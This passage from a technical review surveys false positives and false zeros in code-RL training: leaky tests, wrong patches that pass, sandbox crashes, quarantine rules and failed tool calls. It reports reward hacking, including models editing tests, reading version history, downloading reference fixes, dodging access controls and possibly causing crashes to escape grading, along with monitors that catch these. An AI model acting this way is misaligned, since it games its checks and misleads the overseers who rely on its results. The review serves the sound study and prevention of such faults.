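MBPP, a similar collection of simple Python tasks, has about three tests per task in its original form and 105 in the extended version. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran both sets of tests on solutions written by a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Of the solutions that passed the original tests, 15.3 percent failed the extended ones. These failures are concentrated in particular tasks. Before training, Zhang flagged 77 of 250 tasks because their original tests looked weak. During training, 45.9 percent of the rewarded rollouts on those tasks failed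 the extended tests, compared with 2.1 percent on the rest. A wrong program that passes a fixed set of tests once will pass it every time, so these errors repeat.

A program that fails the extended tests may still be correct, though. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded rollouts that had failed them and could confirm only 47.6 percent as wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36.4 to 60.5 percent. The share was 68.8 percent in an earlier version of the audit, and it fell as Zhang identified more faults in the tests. Some tests rejected correct code, some used inputs that the task did not allow, and some required a convention that the task never stated.

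Automatically generated tests also depend on a reference solution, because its output becomes the expected output. Liu and colleagues found 18 defects in HumanEval's reference solutions, affecting 11 percent of the problems, and rewrote the solutions before generating their tests. One solution was supposed to recognise valid dates but lacked a pair of brackets, so it rejected the 31st of every month. A test generated from it for the input 12-31-1999 would fail every correct program.

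Adding tests can therefore reduce false positives but cause more correct solutions to fail. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that, on one problem, generated tests reduced false positives from 20.28 to 3.00 percent but also lowered the share of correct solutions that passed from 100 to 80.52 percent.

### Wrong patches in larger projects

Real software projects have more behaviour that tests can fail to check. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of bug reports from open-source Python projects, each with tests and the fix that the project's developers adopted, called the gold patch. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a language model to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem, then ran each passing patch and compared its behaviour with the gold patch's. On 11 of 49 tasks (22.4 percent),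 a patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the gold patch.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on verifier errors, cites a figure of 28.5 percent from the first version of Rajan's paper. Rajan's revised version removes three tasks where the supposedly wrong patch was the gold fix.

A stronger attacking model raised the rate to 57.8 percent, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. That attacker could see part of the gold patch, and without it the rate was 32.0 percent. Differences in behavior are also not always errors, because a bug can have several valid fixes. Counting only differences on inputs that the bug report mentions lowers the rates for the two attackers to 8.2 and 21.8 percent.

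Those experiments deliberately searched for weaknesses. To see which errors tests miss in ordinary use, Rajan examined 873 patches that had passed their tests, taken from the data used to train an open coding agent. About 19.4 percent differed from the gold patch on a case that the bug report described, and a reviewing model judged 6.9 percent of the 873 to be wrong fixes. Two other training sets gave 5.4 and 2.3 percent. One of the wrong fixes set a browser cookie for every subdomain even when the option to prevent this was on. No person labelled these cases, so the percentages depend on the judgement of the reviewing models.

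When a language model writes new tests to fix a faulty checker, the tests often reject correct work. Of 105 such tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9 percent) failed on the gold patch. Typical causes were a wrong import path and an assertion that contradicted the function's documentation. Running each new test on the gold patch catches these defects, but it doesn't show that the test rejects the wrong patch it was written to catch. In one run, a language model judged that the new tests had repaired seven of eight faulty tasks, but when Rajan ran the tests, only one repair worked.

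Tests written by people also reject correct work. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that at least 59.4 percent had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit covered only hard tasks, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark.

### Fuzzing the checker before training

Checkers are software, so developers can look for their bugs before training begins. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, used fuzzing, running a program on large numbers of generated inputs to find those it handles wrongly. Ray wrote deliberately faulty checkers in three areas and a strict version of each. The faulty checkers accepted 83.2 percent of wrong answers in arithmetic, 86.9 percent of wrong tool calls and 55.7 percent of wrong programs. The strict versions accepted none. These rates show that ordinary bugs can let through many wrong answers, but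 not how common such bugs are, because Ray chose both the bugs and the inputs.

The faulty arithmetic checker took the first matching number anywhere in the text as the answer. Requiring a marked final answer reduced its false positives from 83 to 23 percent, and a tighter numerical comparison removed the rest.

Ray also ran existing software on some of the generated cases. Math-verify accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray had labelled wrong. In all ten, the right value appeared in the prose but not as a properly marked final answer, so whether these are errors depends on how strict the task is meant to be. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60. Ray reasonably warns that a strict checker can reject correct answers, but here both checkers accepted all 40 correct ones. A set with more unusual formats, like Xin's, would test the warning better. A validator for tool calls also had no false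 positives, but only because it could not parse any of its 80 inputs.

### Tests that do not match the task

A test suite can work perfectly and still check something other than what the task asked for. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how this happens when developers build training tasks automatically from changes to software on GitHub. Their pipeline separates each change into a fix and a set of tests, and keeps the task if the tests fail before the fix and pass after it. This shows that the tests respond to the fix, but not that someone reading the instructions could work out what the tests require.

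Some wrong verdicts come from the instructions, which may be only a few words long or refer to a private discussion that the model cannot read. The tests can also be at fault. Some require the output to contain a spelling mistake from the original fix, so a program that spells the word correctly fails. Others check behaviour unrelated to the instructions, which can also produce false positives. Rajan found two training tasks where a patch that did nothing about the reported problem could still earn the reward.

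The Qwen Team built an automated filter for such tasks. An AI agent explores the project, runs commands, reads the tests, and judges whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. The filter decides each verdict by a vote across several runs. The team scored the verdicts against human labels using F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. When the agent had the gold patch, the filter scored about 91 on clarity but only 81 on whether the tests matched. The second judgement is harder because the agent has to infer from source code what the tests cover.

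Faulty tasks were much more common among those a model had never solved, so a solve rate of zero can mean that a task is broken rather than difficult. Training on the filtered tasks improved an internal model's results on two software benchmarks and left its results on a third about the same.

### Reward hacking as a false positive

Reward hacking means obtaining the reward without doing the intended task. The Qwen Team treats it as a special case of false positives. In an ordinary false positive, the tests happen to miss a mistake in a genuine attempt, whereas in reward hacking the model's behaviour exploits a weakness. If a model can learn to trigger a false positive, the error is exploitable, and training can make it more frequent.

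In software tasks, the model may obtain information about the solution that it was not supposed to have. The resulting patch can be good software and correctly pass the tests, but counting it as the model's own solution is a false positive. A verifier that checks only the final files cannot detect this.

The Qwen Team therefore added a monitor that examines the actions recorded in each rollout and penalises suspicious ones during training. Another AI agent regularly reviewed new rollouts for shortcuts that the monitor had missed, and the team added recurring ones to its list. Averaged over three software benchmarks, the results were:

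| Outcome | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no flagged behaviour | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests, flagged behaviour | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total of the other two rows fell by almost 8 percentage points. A developer who looked only at the test results would have preferred the model that was exploiting the tests.

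The fall from 28.57 to 0.56 percent is weaker evidence because the monitor used in training also counted the exploited passes. A model that learned a shortcut outside the monitor's list would look like a clean success in the first row. The improvement in that row is still large, but an independent review of the rollouts would make it more convincing.

### What decides the direction of the error

Test suites and answer checkers tend to err in opposite directions, for a logical reason. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) considers checks for necessary conditions, which every correct solution must meet. Failing such a check is evidence of a mistake, but passing doesn't prove the solution correct. A good software test is a check of this kind. For example, any correct sorting program must put 3, 1, 2 in order, but many incorrect ones can too, so the test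 can err only by accepting an incorrect program. An exact match with a correct reference answer is normally a sufficient condition instead. It guarantees that the answer is right, but many right answers don't match, so this check can err only by rejecting a right answer.

The pattern breaks down when a check loses the property that protected it. With a loose tolerance, a numerical match is no longer sufficient for correctness, which is how Xin's cascade came to accept 10,001 for 10,000. Passing a test that requires a particular misspelling is no longer necessary for correctness, so the test rejects correct programs. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their survey that the direction of a verifier's errors depends on what it checks and who built it, not on the family it belongs to.

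It matters who built the checker, because whoever writes a test must know what every correct solution has to do. The language models in Rajan's experiment often got this wrong, but machine-written checks can also work well. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs to check proposed counterexamples to mathematical statements. One of the paper's authors independently judged 177 of a model's outputs and traced no error to a faulty checking program. A likely reason is that a counterexample only has to satisfy conditions given in the statement, while the correct behaviour of a software project depends partly on unwritten conventions.

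Language models that judge answers directly lack this logical protection and can err in both directions. Gupta and Joshi cite one that accepted 33.6 percent of incorrect answers and rejected 16.2 percent of correct ones. A reward model in another study accepted only 2.0 percent of incorrect answers but rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones.

Combining the two kinds of checker can help. Huang and colleagues used a small language model to recheck only the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. This recovered about 3 percentage points of the correct answers, and more than 98 percent of the accepted answers were still correct. They also fine-tuned a judging model, which classified a fixed set of answers more accurately but was easier to exploit once another model trained against it. A judge's error rate on existing answers is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work as a source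 of reward.

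## Crashes, timeouts and other faults of the execution environment

When the execution environment fails, the affected rollout usually produces no usable result and gets a reward of 0. These false zeros are hard to avoid because the servers must start sandboxes, run code and return output for thousands of rollouts at once.

### How busy servers produce false zeros

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model writes Python to carry out everyday tasks in nine simulated apps. Each training step used 2,880 rollouts averaging about 42 turns, or roughly 120,000 turns, so a fault that hits one turn in 10,000 would occur about twelve times per step. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on a model for coding agents, calls server crashes, network problems and slowdowns inevitable at scale. In its training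 system, every server regularly signals that it is working, and a monitor shuts down unhealthy servers and sends retries to healthy ones.

Several rollouts often share a machine, so when one program uses up the memory, the operating system may kill a process that belongs to a different rollout. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes DeepSeek's sandbox system, reports that ordinary commands and simple mistakes by models have caused infrastructure failures.

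Slow sandbox starts also cause faults. Each sandbox starts from a container image, a packaged copy of the software that a task needs. The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how large images filled the team's server disks to about 95 percent at peak times. The servers then deleted old files almost continuously to make room, which slowed some sandboxes so much that they timed out. These timeouts ruined 6 to 7 percent of all rollouts. Deleting images early when later steps were unlikely to need them reduced disk use to about 60 percent and the share of ruined rollouts to below 1 percent.

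Average delays hide the slowest cases. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) timed 3,699 rollouts on software tasks. Half of the sandboxes were ready within 7.7 seconds, but the slowest 1 percent took more than 275 seconds. Verification took a median of 4.1 seconds, but the slowest 1 percent took more than 15 minutes. With a single time limit for the whole rollout, a slow start would use up the model's working time, so Du and colleagues set a separate limit for each stage.

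Some faults of the environment look like the model's own mistakes in calling tools. In *ClawGym II*, Song, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained models through existing agent programs that parsed tool calls while the model was still writing them. The parser occasionally cut off a call that the model had written correctly. Song and colleagues fixed this by holding back the text until the turn was complete and parsing it once.

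Other faults don't stop the rollout but make its reward wrong. Programs read some of their settings from environment variables, which the operating system supplies. The KwaiKAT Team found that variables set during sandbox startup could override the system's configuration, so some verifiers ran with the wrong settings. This flipped the reward on 6 to 7 percent of samples. A fix reduced that to less than 1 percent. A software project that did not build completely can have a similar effect, because its tests may fail whatever the model does.

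### Why false zeros follow behaviour

A rollout that runs longer gives the servers more chances to fail, so faults can favour some ways of working over others. If faults struck rollouts at random, they would only weaken the training signal.

Suppose each tool call has a 0.1 percent chance of hitting a fault that ruins the rollout and gives it a reward of zero. The chance of such a fault is about 1 percent in a rollout with 10 calls and 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent, in one with 100 calls. If a 10-call method and a 100-call method would each solve a task half the time without faults, their observed success rates are 49.5 and 45.2 percent. The gap is small, but on average it favours the shorter method in every group. Over thousands of groups, training moves the model towards that method even though neither is better.

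In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) draw the same conclusion from training a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a team of agents. They found that false zeros correlate with the model's behaviour and so bias learning, whereas uncorrelated ones would only add noise. They also distinguish false zeros from lost sessions. A training system can retry or drop a session it detects as lost, but it treats a zero from the verifier as a real outcome.

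Heavy programs are at risk for a different reason, because they come closest to the memory and time limits. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compared different hardware allowances on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that models solve from a command line. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous allowances. This result comes from evaluation, but similar limits also affect rewards in training.

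Rollouts can also become more likely to hit a fault as the model learns, because they can get longer. In one run by Du and colleagues, the average rollout grew from 46.6 to 83.1 turns. If each turn made one call and each call had a 0.1 percent chance of a fault, the share of ruined rollouts would rise from 4.6 to 8.0 percent with no change in the servers.

Faults can also affect some types of task more than others. *iCoder-27B* (2026), which describes a model for industrial programming, lists compiler crashes, simulation timeouts and GPU failures among the events that prevent a verdict. Scoring them all as zero penalises the tasks that depend on the faulty component, and developers can then mistake a broken server for a weakness in the model. In group-relative training, the model learns nothing from a task if a fault ruins every rollout in the group, but if it ruins only some, the rewards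 appear to separate success from failure when the difference is partly luck.

### What developers found when they checked

During early training of the previous KAT-Coder model, runs often crashed or improved very slowly. The KwaiKAT Team blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort tuning it and trying alternatives. They later audited a sample of early rollouts and found that roughly 16 percent contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox.

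In the worst cases, a single misalignment at the sandbox boundary left about 40 later observations empty. The model kept writing code but received nothing back. Its reasoning would look increasingly confused, and the training update would penalise all of it.

After the repairs, the error rate fell from roughly 16 percent to below 2 percent, and training collapses became about ten times rarer. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* contains no controlled comparison, so other changes during the same period may have contributed. The 16 percent includes every rollout with any sandbox failure, and some of those may still have received the right reward.

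Du and colleagues recorded six ways the reward stopped reflecting the model's work. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model through three coding-agent programs (OpenHands, Claude Code and OpenCode) and measured how often each problem occurred before they introduced a remedy.

| Problem | How often | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the project's version history | 4.6–20.5% | Hide the history while the model works |
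| The model downloads the reference fix | 1.9% | Restrict network access |
| The model edits the tests | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading and undo such edits |
| The verifier applies the reference fix itself | 2.5% | Remove the affected tasks |
| The verifier needs network access | Not measured | Package everything it needs in advance |
| The project does not build completely | Not measured | Stop at the first build error and report a failed setup |

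The top half of the table lists reward hacking, and the bottom half lists problems unrelated to the model's behaviour. If the reference fix is applied during grading, a rollout can pass whatever the model did, so faulty infrastructure can cause false positives as well as false zeros.

Faults also distorted the team's own evaluations. The team tested the same starting model four times, with different numbers of rollouts running in parallel, and initially scored every task lost to a fault as zero. The four results differed by up to 2.4 percentage points. When the team counted only tasks that had run, the spread shrank to 0.8 points. In another run, a failure in task setup meant that only 60 of 172 rollouts reached verification. The validation reward fell from 0.556 to 0.150 as a result, which looked like a collapse of the model.

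Some collapses have causes other than server faults. In a different run with a 30-billion-parameter model, the training reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050, although setup failures never exceeded 1.6 percent of rollouts around that time. The model had stopped making tool calls and was writing its commands as ordinary text, so none of them ran.

The broadest audit is by Zarov and colleagues, who trained on 147 environments. Every one to three days, they extracted records of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions, including all tool results, errors and the reason each session ended. They looked for impossible events (such as a session with two final results), high rates of lost sessions, suspicious commands, and large clusters of sessions with exactly the same score. They also rebuilt the work submitted in the three best sessions in each environment and examined what it did.

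The audits led to 305 fixes in 114 environments. Faults that ended whole sessions, such as server stalls and out-of-memory kills, required fixes in 49 environments. Broken tasks and wrong grading affected 34, and in another group of 24, agents working at the same time interfered with one another through shared files or counters. These counts don't measure how many rewards were wrong, because an environment counts once whether a fault affected one session or thousands.

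### Faults that the learning curve does not show

Developers often take a rising reward curve as a sign that the environment works. Gou and Lu (2026) tested this assumption in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, using four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum. They introduced faults that raised no error into the data passing between the simulation and the training program, for example by replacing a reward with zero, repeating an old observation or skipping a step.

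Unless the fault affected every value, a threshold on the learning curve caught at most one faulty run in ten. Comparing a run with ten fault-free runs caught at most 21 percent. Normal variation between runs hid the rest, since changing the random seed typically moved the final score about as much as the fault did. Setting every pendulum reward to zero even produced the best possible score in the log, because rewards in that task are normally negative.

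Keeping two records worked much better. One recorded what each environment received and returned at every step, and the other recorded what the training program sent and received. Gou and Lu compared the two, and this detected and located the fault in all 585 faulty runs where they used the method. On the pendulum task, the method added a median of 3 percent to training time.

Most undetected faults did little harm to the final policy. Both checks of the learning curve missed 728 faulty runs, but only five of these fell short of the fault-free average by more than three standard deviations. This is less reassuring for language models, because these control tasks give a reward at every step, so one corrupted value is a small part of the signal, whereas a reasoning model may get a single reward for a whole rollout. Gou and Lu warn that the result may not hold for sparse rewards or long tasks.

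Comparing records also cannot reveal a fault inside the environment, such as a verifier that runs with the wrong settings and returns the wrong verdict, because both records then contain the same wrong value. The comparison might have caught the KwaiKAT Team's empty observations if the sandbox had produced output that was lost in transit.

### A rule for removing faults

Once developers can recognise some faults, they must decide how to treat the affected rollouts. CANOPY, a method from Pu and colleagues, has an explicit rule for rollouts that end without a verdict. If the model caused the failure, the rollout scores 0, like any wrong answer. If the server software traces the failure to itself, the system quarantines the rollout, removing it from training.

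| The rollout scores 0 | The system removes the rollout |
|---|---|
| The model's code loops forever or makes excessive calls until time runs out | A server process crashes or stops responding |
| The rollout's own memory use exceeds its limit | The system kills the process because another rollout used up the memory |
| The model's requests corrupt the state of its own rollout | Corrupted state spreads from one rollout to another |
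| | A request fails within the server infrastructure |

Either the model's code or the execution environment can cause an out-of-memory error, so the error message alone is not enough to identify the cause. The server also has to track which rollout was using the memory. Pu and colleagues reduce the number of such cases by limiting each process's memory, isolating rollouts from one another and replacing unhealthy processes.

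A rollout with a fault partway through can sometimes be kept. If a command fails once and the model recovers, the verifier's result can still be valid. The KwaiKAT Team deliberately includes faults in its training data (missing packages, temporary command failures and truncated outputs) so that the model learns to carry on when they happen in use.

### Why removal must come before scoring

Suppose a group of eight rollouts contains three successes, three genuine failures and two server crashes. If the system gives the crashes a reward of 0, the advantages are about +1.29 for each success and −0.77 for each failure or crash, as in the earlier example of the missing print statement. Masking the crashes after computing the advantages keeps their tokens out of the update, but they have already lowered the group's mean and changed its standard deviation. If the system removes the crashes before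 computing the advantages, three successes and three failures remain, with advantages of +1 and −1.

| Treatment of the crashes | Each success | Each failure | Each crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as failures | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Scored first, masked later | +1.29 | −0.77 | No update |
| Removed first | +1 | −1 | No update |

Late masking therefore rewards the successes too much and penalises the failures too little. The advantages of the six remaining rollouts add up to about +1.55 instead of 0, so the update also reinforces whatever the successes and failures have in common.

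The error is larger when crashes outnumber real results. If one rollout succeeds and the other seven crash, late masking gives the success an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible value in a group of eight, although there is no genuine failure to compare it with. Removing the crashes first leaves a group of one, which should produce no update. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) also excludes removed rollouts from the group's statistics, and it drops any group with fewer than two rollouts left.

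Pu and colleagues apply the same principle when they average the loss. They divide it by the number of tokens the model wrote across the whole batch, excluding tokens from removed rollouts. Counting those tokens would make the update from a batch with many crashes too small for the valid rollouts it contains.

Song and colleagues likewise exclude rollouts with explicit sandbox failures, such as connection errors and failed starts, from both the advantage calculation and the update. *SWE-Master* (2026), which describes the training of software agents, does the same when a container fails to start. Published descriptions do not always make clear whether failures are removed before or after the advantages are calculated. Du and colleagues write that they exclude infrastructure failures from the calculation, but their formula takes the standard deviation over the whole group and applies the mask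 afterwards. Anyone who implements the formula as printed would therefore include the failures in the standard deviation.

Removal has a cost, because a smaller group is less likely to contain both a success and a failure. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of n rollouts is mixed is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

On a hard task where each rollout succeeds with probability p = 0.05, the chance of at least one success is 34 percent with eight rollouts and 26 percent with six. Pu and colleagues used groups of 32, where losing a quarter of the rollouts lowers the chance from 81 to 71 percent. Retrying the lost rollouts restores the group's size but takes more compute.

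Removing or retrying faulted rollouts does not fully break the link between faults and behaviour. In the earlier example with a short and a long method, the surviving rollouts of both would succeed half the time, so the long method would no longer look worse. But it would still appear less often in the training data, because more of its rollouts would be missing.

### The gain on AppWorld

Before Pu and colleagues built their reliability system, similar training runs stopped improving at a score of about 47 percent on AppWorld tasks. Pu and colleagues attribute this to silent corruption of the environment. After they stabilised the servers, comparable runs reached 73 to 74 percent in the same evaluation.

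The difference of about 26 percentage points between the runs before and after stabilisation is larger than any measured effect of changing the training method itself. Reducing the group size from 32 to 8 lowered performance by 16.4 points, and splitting each batch into two updates lowered it by 17.4. The training-method comparisons were more careful, because each changed one setting of a fixed recipe, whereas the runs before and after stabilisation were merely similar. However, each variant was run only once.

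The gain also can't be credited to the quarantine rule alone, because the system prevents some faults by isolating rollouts and replacing faulty processes. Pu and colleagues could not separate the benefit of fewer false zeros from the benefit of losing fewer rollouts. Quarantine removes only the remaining faults that are detected and does nothing about silent corruption, so prevention may well account for most of the improvement.

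They also did not record how many rollouts the rule removed, so it could have affected one in a thousand or one in ten. They say it would help to retrain with every quarantined rollout scored as a failure, but they did not run that experiment.

Another weakness is that the server uses a fallible heuristic to determine whether it or the model caused a fault. Attributing a server fault to the model produces a false zero. If the heuristic instead attributes the model's fault to the server, a real failure disappears from the group and the model looks better than it is. Pu and colleagues know of no exact method of attributing faults when a model can run arbitrary code inside the environment.

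### Can a model benefit from causing a crash?

Removing attempts that end in environment faults from training gives the model an incentive to cause those faults. Suppose a model succeeds in 50 of 100 attempts. If 25 of the 50 failures crash the server instead, and the system removes them, the success rate among the remaining attempts rises from 50 to 67 percent. Training with removal tends to increase this rate, even though the model has solved no additional tasks.

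The incentive to cause crashes is weaker than the incentive created by an ordinary false positive. A removed rollout contributes nothing to the update, so training never directly reinforces the actions that led to the crash. Training does make ordinary failures less likely, which leaves more probability for other behavior, including crashes. For crashes to become more common this way, the model would have to cause them mainly when it was about to fail, and the system would have to keep classifying them as server faults.

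Models sometimes damage their environments. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* describes a model that tried to get around access controls while searching for answers, corrupted a file system and forced it to shut down. Zarov and colleagues found models probing the surrounding platform in 25 environments, and some of these actions ended the model's own session. Neither case shows a model learning to crash a server to avoid a bad grade. However, Zarov and colleagues rejected a design in which grading would stop with an error if a protective layer failed, because a model could have disabled the layer and so escaped every grade.

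Developers therefore limit which failures they excuse. The training system in *iCoder-27B* retries only when the error is on a closed list of infrastructure errors, and every other execution failure counts against the model. The safest entry on such a list is a container that fails to start, because the model has not yet done anything that could have caused the failure.

Timeouts are harder to handle, and developers do so in different ways. Pu and colleagues score a timeout as 0 if the model's own code caused it. Du and colleagues remove rollouts that exceed the time limit but keep the verdict on those that reach a turn or token limit. Timeouts and failed setups together led them to remove 2.4 percent of rollouts in OpenHands, 6.4 percent in OpenCode and 7.1 percent in Claude Code, where timeouts were the main cause. Removing rollouts that time out means slow code is not penalized, as with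 the time-limit rule described earlier.

Pu and colleagues were stricter when they applied their method to software repair, scoring a crash, a timeout or a missing patch −0.2 and a patch that fails its tests 0. In a group with three successes, three wrong patches and two crashes, each crash gets an advantage of about −0.99 and each wrong patch about −0.61. This removes any benefit from crashing, but it also penalizes a server fault more than a wrong patch when the fault is wrongly attributed to the model.

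Two checks would make it safer to remove rollouts affected by faults. One is to rerun the same commands in a fresh sandbox, since a crash that recurs on a healthy machine probably comes from the model's code. The other is to track the share of rollouts removed for each task during training. If that share rises while the servers are otherwise healthy, the model could be causing the faults, or its rollouts could be getting longer, so someone would have to read the rollouts to find out.

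The choice of rule matters less when faults are rare. At the KwaiKAT Team's early rate of 16 percent, counting every doubtful case against the model would have wrongly given a zero to as many as one rollout in six. Below 2 percent, this strict rule does far less damage and leaves the model little to gain from a crash.

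## Successful rollouts that contain failed tool calls

Server crashes and verifier errors can give good work a reward of 0. The opposite problem arises when a rollout reaches the right answer even though some of its code failed. The reward is right for the answer, but the training update also reinforces the failed code.

*rStar2-Agent* (Shang, Liu et al., 2025) includes an example from a 14-billion-parameter model that solves mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. The task concerns polynomials of the form x¹⁰⁰ − axᵏ + b that are divisible by (x − 1)². The model works out in prose that k can be any divisor of 100 below 100, then writes code to confirm that the division leaves no remainder. The code crashes at `sp.Poly(rem).is_zero`, apparently because the algebra package SymPy can't build a polynomial from a bare 0 unless the code names the variable. The mathematics was right, so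 this was a tool error. After reading the traceback, the model prints the remainders instead, gets eight zeros, and adds up the eight values of k to get its answer, 117.

### What the failed call earns

Xu and colleagues, who developed CLEANER, object that GRPO gives failed code the same credit as the code written to fix it. Like Shang and colleagues, they conclude that outcome rewards reinforce bad tool use.

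That conclusion is too quick, because failed calls also appear in rollouts with wrong answers, where they get a negative advantage. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, worked out the balance. Suppose a share q of the rollouts for a task contain a certain flawed step, and this step lowers the chance of success from s to s − r. The average reward is then s − qr, and rollouts with the flawed step fall short of it by

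(s − qr) − (s − r) = r(1 − q)

On average, then, the update discourages the step whenever it does any harm. Multiplying the shortfall by q, the share of rollouts with the step, gives the total pressure against it, qr(1 − q). (This leaves out the division by the standard deviation.)

The pressure against failed calls can be very weak. Suppose a model solves a problem 80 percent of the time without a failed call and 75 percent of the time with one, and 15 percent of its rollouts contain one. Rollouts with a failed call then earn 0.05 × 0.85, or about 0.04, less than the average reward. The standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.4, so this difference is a tenth of the ordinary variation between rollouts. The pressure also fades as the mistake becomes rarer, and it disappears if the model always recovers, because failed calls then don't lower its success rate. Outcome rewards therefore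 do little to remove errors that rarely change the outcome, though this doesn't mean they teach the model to make them.

This would explain what Shang and colleagues saw when they tracked the share of tool calls that failed within correctly answered rollouts. Under plain GRPO the share fell at first, then levelled off at around 15 percent for Qwen2.5-32B and 10 percent for Qwen3-14B.

Failed calls can also become more common during training. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models on mathematics with a code interpreter and rewarded only the outcome. The share of tool-using rollouts with at least one failed call rose from 30.0 to 38.4 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 40.3 to 41.4 percent for the 4-billion-parameter model. A rollout with more calls is more likely to contain a failure, so the failure rate per call may not have risen.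 In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the larger model's share fell from 27.0 to 18.3 percent.

Liu and colleagues offer another reason mistakes survive, which they call gradient coupling. An update that makes one action more likely also changes the probability of similar actions in similar contexts. They confirmed this in ALFWorld by updating a model on one action and measuring how the probabilities of others changed. Pointless repetition was more common in failed rollouts than in successful ones, so its average advantage should have been negative. Yet the model became more consistent in some of its repetitions. Something similar may happen with tool calls, because good and bad code also share most of their text, but they did not test that.

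### What error messages do to later steps

The failed code and its traceback also stay in the context, the text that the model reads before each later step. They can lower accuracy both in training and in use, regardless of the rollout's reward.

In ordinary ALFWorld rollouts by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, Wang and colleagues found a success rate of 40.1 percent when the context contained no errors and 6.7 percent when errors made up at least 40 percent of it. Much of that gap could simply mean that hard tasks cause more errors. To isolate the effect of the text, the researchers stopped rollouts partway and continued them from the same state, with the same number of actions left. They inserted either failed actions with their error messages or neutral turns of the same length. The success rate changed as follows, in percentage points:

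| Turns inserted | Failed actions | Neutral turns | Extra loss from errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.3 to −4.7 | −0.9 to −2.3 | 2.0 to 3.8 |
| 2 | −5.7 to −6.0 | −3.0 to −3.8 | 1.9 to 3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 to −8.8 | −5.6 to −5.9 | 2.6 to 2.9 |

Error text therefore did more harm than other text, but with three turns most of the loss came from the length itself. The inserted failures also left the environment unchanged and gave the model little to learn from. A Python traceback often shows which line to fix, so on a coding task it could do less harm, or even help on balance.

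### Choosing the cleaner successes

Shang and colleagues wanted fewer failed calls without a penalty for them, which they thought would invite reward hacking and discourage exploration early in training. They kept the outcome reward and changed which rollouts reach the update. Their method, GRPO-RoC (for "resampling on correct"), works like this:

1. The model generates 2G rollouts for a task, twice the number the update will use. In their training G was 16, so the model generated 32.
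2. The verifier separates the successes from the failures.
3. The system keeps a random half of the failures, so that the model still sees many ways of going wrong.
4. It gives each success a penalty score for tool errors and untidy format, and keeps half of the successes, favouring low scores.
5. It computes advantages from the G rollouts it kept and updates the model.

The penalty score has two parts:

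p_err = failed calls / all calls, or 0.5 if the rollout makes no calls

p_format = min(1, (answer blocks − 1) / turns), or 1 if there is no answer block

An answer block is the tagged passage that holds the final answer, and a rollout should have exactly one. The value of 0.5 for a rollout without tool calls makes it less likely to be kept than one with a few errors, which encourages the model to use the tool. The chance of keeping a successful rollout is inversely proportional to p_err + p_format. This is undefined for a clean rollout, whose total penalty is 0, so an implementation has to add a small constant or treat that case separately.

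Suppose that G is 4 and that the model produces four successes and four failures. With a constant of 0.1 added to each penalty, drawing two of the four successes gives these chances:

| Successful rollout | Penalty | Chance of being kept |
|---|---|---|
| Five calls, none failed | 0 | 91% |
| Four calls, one failed | 0.25 | 56% |
| No calls | 0.5 | 34% |
| Four calls, three failed; two answer blocks in four turns | 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 | 19% |

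A random choice would keep each rollout half the time. The system halves both the successes and the failures, so the success rate stays at one half and the advantages stay at +1 and −1, apart from slight rounding differences when the counts are odd. If the messy rollout is kept, its failed calls still get +1. But failed calls now appear less often among the successes and just as often among the failures, so their average advantage becomes negative even when they did no harm. This discourages failed calls, which a plain outcome reward would not do.

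When a program prints nothing, the interpreter returns what an interactive notebook would show, which prevents some of the missing-print errors described earlier.

To test the method, Shang and colleagues trained the same model for 300 steps with ordinary groups of 16 rollouts and all other settings unchanged. GRPO-RoC had higher accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 throughout and produced shorter responses, and its share of failed calls kept falling instead of levelling off. They plotted these results but did not give exact values. After 510 steps, the finished model scored 80.6 percent on AIME 2024 and 69.8 percent on AIME 2025. These scores were competitive in August 2025.

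The comparison doesn't show that removing tool errors caused the gain, because the selection rule also favours tidy formatting and tool use, and nobody tested the three effects separately. GRPO-RoC also generated twice as many rollouts, and using all 32 might have helped too, given how much Pu and colleagues gained on AppWorld from larger groups.

Shang and colleagues also tried a stricter filter that was less likely to keep successful rollouts with repeated short sequences of words, but it worsened the model's reasoning scores. Some of the repetition was useful, such as when the model made two similar tool calls with different inputs to check a result.

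### Rewriting the failed call

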